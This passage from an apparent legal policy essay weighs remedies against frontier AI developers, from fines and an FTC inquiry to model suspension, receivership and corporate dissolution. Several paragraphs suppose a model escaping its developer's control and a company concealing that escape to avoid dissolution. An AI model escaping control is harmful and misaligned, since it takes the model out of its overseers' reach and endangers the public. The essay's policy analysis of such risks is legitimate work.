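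The study is good evidence that a conviction does not usually put a company out of business, but prosecutors had chosen which companies to charge. If they spared those that a conviction would have destroyed, the 51 companies in the study were more likely than average to survive one. Andersen was a partnership and so was not in the sample. Markoff allowed for such cases, and would keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten.

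By that test, a leading AI developer could probably survive a conviction today. It needs no licence to train or sell models, so the main thing it would formally lose might be government contracts. The Defense Department barred Anthropic from defense work in 2026, and the company's revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, OpenAI or Anthropic would lose its core business if it lost its charter.

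### Dissolution as a punishment

In *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Ramirez argues for a corporate death penalty. Ramirez compares corporations to the machines in *The Terminator*, which turn against the people who made them, and quotes an old warning that these "artificial beings" might become their creators' masters. The machines were a metaphor for corporate power, but some people now fear that an AI company might literally build them.

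Supporters can argue that fines become an ordinary business expense for a rich company. Purdue's second guilty plea suggests that the first had not changed the company enough. Prison keeps a dangerous person away from the public, and dissolution is the nearest equivalent for a corporation. The threat of dissolution would also give shareholders a strong reason to elect careful directors, at least where founders do not control the votes.

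*Indicting Corporations Revisited* draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that a corporation can't go to jail, and argues that the Andersen prosecution was a mistake. A corporation can't feel ashamed either, so a criminal case achieves little that a civil one could not. Strict civil penalties can fall on the part of the business that broke the law, with far less harm to innocent people. On this view, prosecutors should charge a company only if no combination of civil penalties would be enough.

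The harm to innocent staff would be different at an AI developer, where researchers could find new jobs within weeks but office staff and suppliers' employees might not. Customers would be the larger group of bystanders, and a judge would know that many of them might blame the court when the service stopped.

This reluctance weakens deterrence, because a penalty deters only if people expect someone to impose it. Suppose a developer's owners think there is a one in 1,000 chance that a violation will lead to dissolution and cost them $300 billion. The expected cost is $300 million, while a $3 billion fine with an even chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, five times as much. TD Bank kept its charter after a major money-laundering case, so the owners might reasonably think even one in 1,000 is too high.

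A very severe penalty can also encourage concealment. A developer that would be dissolved if officials learned of an escaped model has a strong reason not to report the escape. Once it expects to be dissolved anyway, it has little more to lose from further violations.

Direct evidence on whether harsher punishment reduces corporate crime is scarce. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* finds that American companies became less likely to face prosecution over about a decade while their fines grew. The study has to use indirect measures to judge whether misconduct rose as a result, because much corporate crime is never detected. Nobody has studied the effect of dissolution on large companies, because there are almost no cases.

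### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their safety incidents since the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 14 it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

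On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency named only Anthropic, but a spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic was presenting its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that the government would probably continue to single it out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's new task force on superintelligence, so the inquiry is close to an administration that has already retaliated against Anthropic once, as Judge Lin found. However, the demands to OpenAI and others are some evidence that the FTC has a broader purpose.

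The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely told customers that outsiders had tested a model, that would clearly be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A model's escape might qualify, but the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, and a near miss may not have caused any.

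The FTC cannot revoke a state charter, but it can come close by banning a company from its own line of business. In a speech, the FTC official Mufarrige (2026) cites a November 2025 settlement that permanently banned Seek Capital and its chief executive from providing business financing. A ban on training frontier models would leave OpenAI or Anthropic with little to do, though a later commission could lift it. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own 2024 order against the AI company Rytr because it thought the case unduly burdened innovation (Ensor and Feldman 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*).

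### Remedies short of dissolution

| Remedy | Speed | Reversible? | Effect on the model | Effect on bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Months to years | Yes, by repayment | None directly | Small |
| Damages | Usually years, and after the harm | Yes, by repayment | None directly | Pays victims who sue and win |
| Injunction | Days in an emergency | Yes | Stops a particular test, use or release | Usually small |
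| Suspension of a model | Same day | Yes | Offline, with the weights intact | Users lose the service for a time |
| Ordered deletion | Months | No | Destroyed, if officials find every copy | Users must switch; most staff keep their jobs |
| Receivership | Days to weeks | Mostly | The receiver decides | Service can continue |
| Removal of officers | Years, if it needs a trial | Partly | None directly | Small, unless staff leave in protest |
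| Forced sale | A year or more | Hardly | Passes to a new owner | Service can continue; competition may shrink |
| Dissolution | Years | Hardly, once the sales begin | Passes to a buyer unless the order prevents it | Users, staff and some creditors may lose heavily |

Suspension is the best remedy while officials are still working out how dangerous a model is. Anthropic could restore the two models it took offline in June as soon as the Commerce Department lifted its controls. If the models had been deleted by mistake, nobody could have restored them. An injunction can also stop a training run or an internal test, which suspending a public service would not.

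Damages are a suitable remedy for smaller accidents, and they may be easier to win than developers expect. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge carelessness by what precautions are reasonable, even if the whole industry takes fewer. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owners responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, though most tugboats had none. So a developer that skipped an affordable safeguard could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals had skipped it too.

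A forced sale has much the same weakness as an ordinary winding up, because someone else gets the model. It is also slow. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app, and ByteDance completed a deal only in January 2026. Removing officers is more precise, but a court that removed a popular chief executive might face an employee revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

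Receivership would be the most useful of these remedies against a developer that repeatedly evaded court orders. The receiver could stop dangerous work, open the records to investigators and keep the safer models running, and the court could return the company to its owners if they won on appeal. But receivers are usually lawyers or accountants, so they would depend on the developer's engineers to tell them which models were safe and whether anyone had copied the weights. Before a state tried this, it would need to find outside specialists who could secure a frontier model on the day the judge signed the order.
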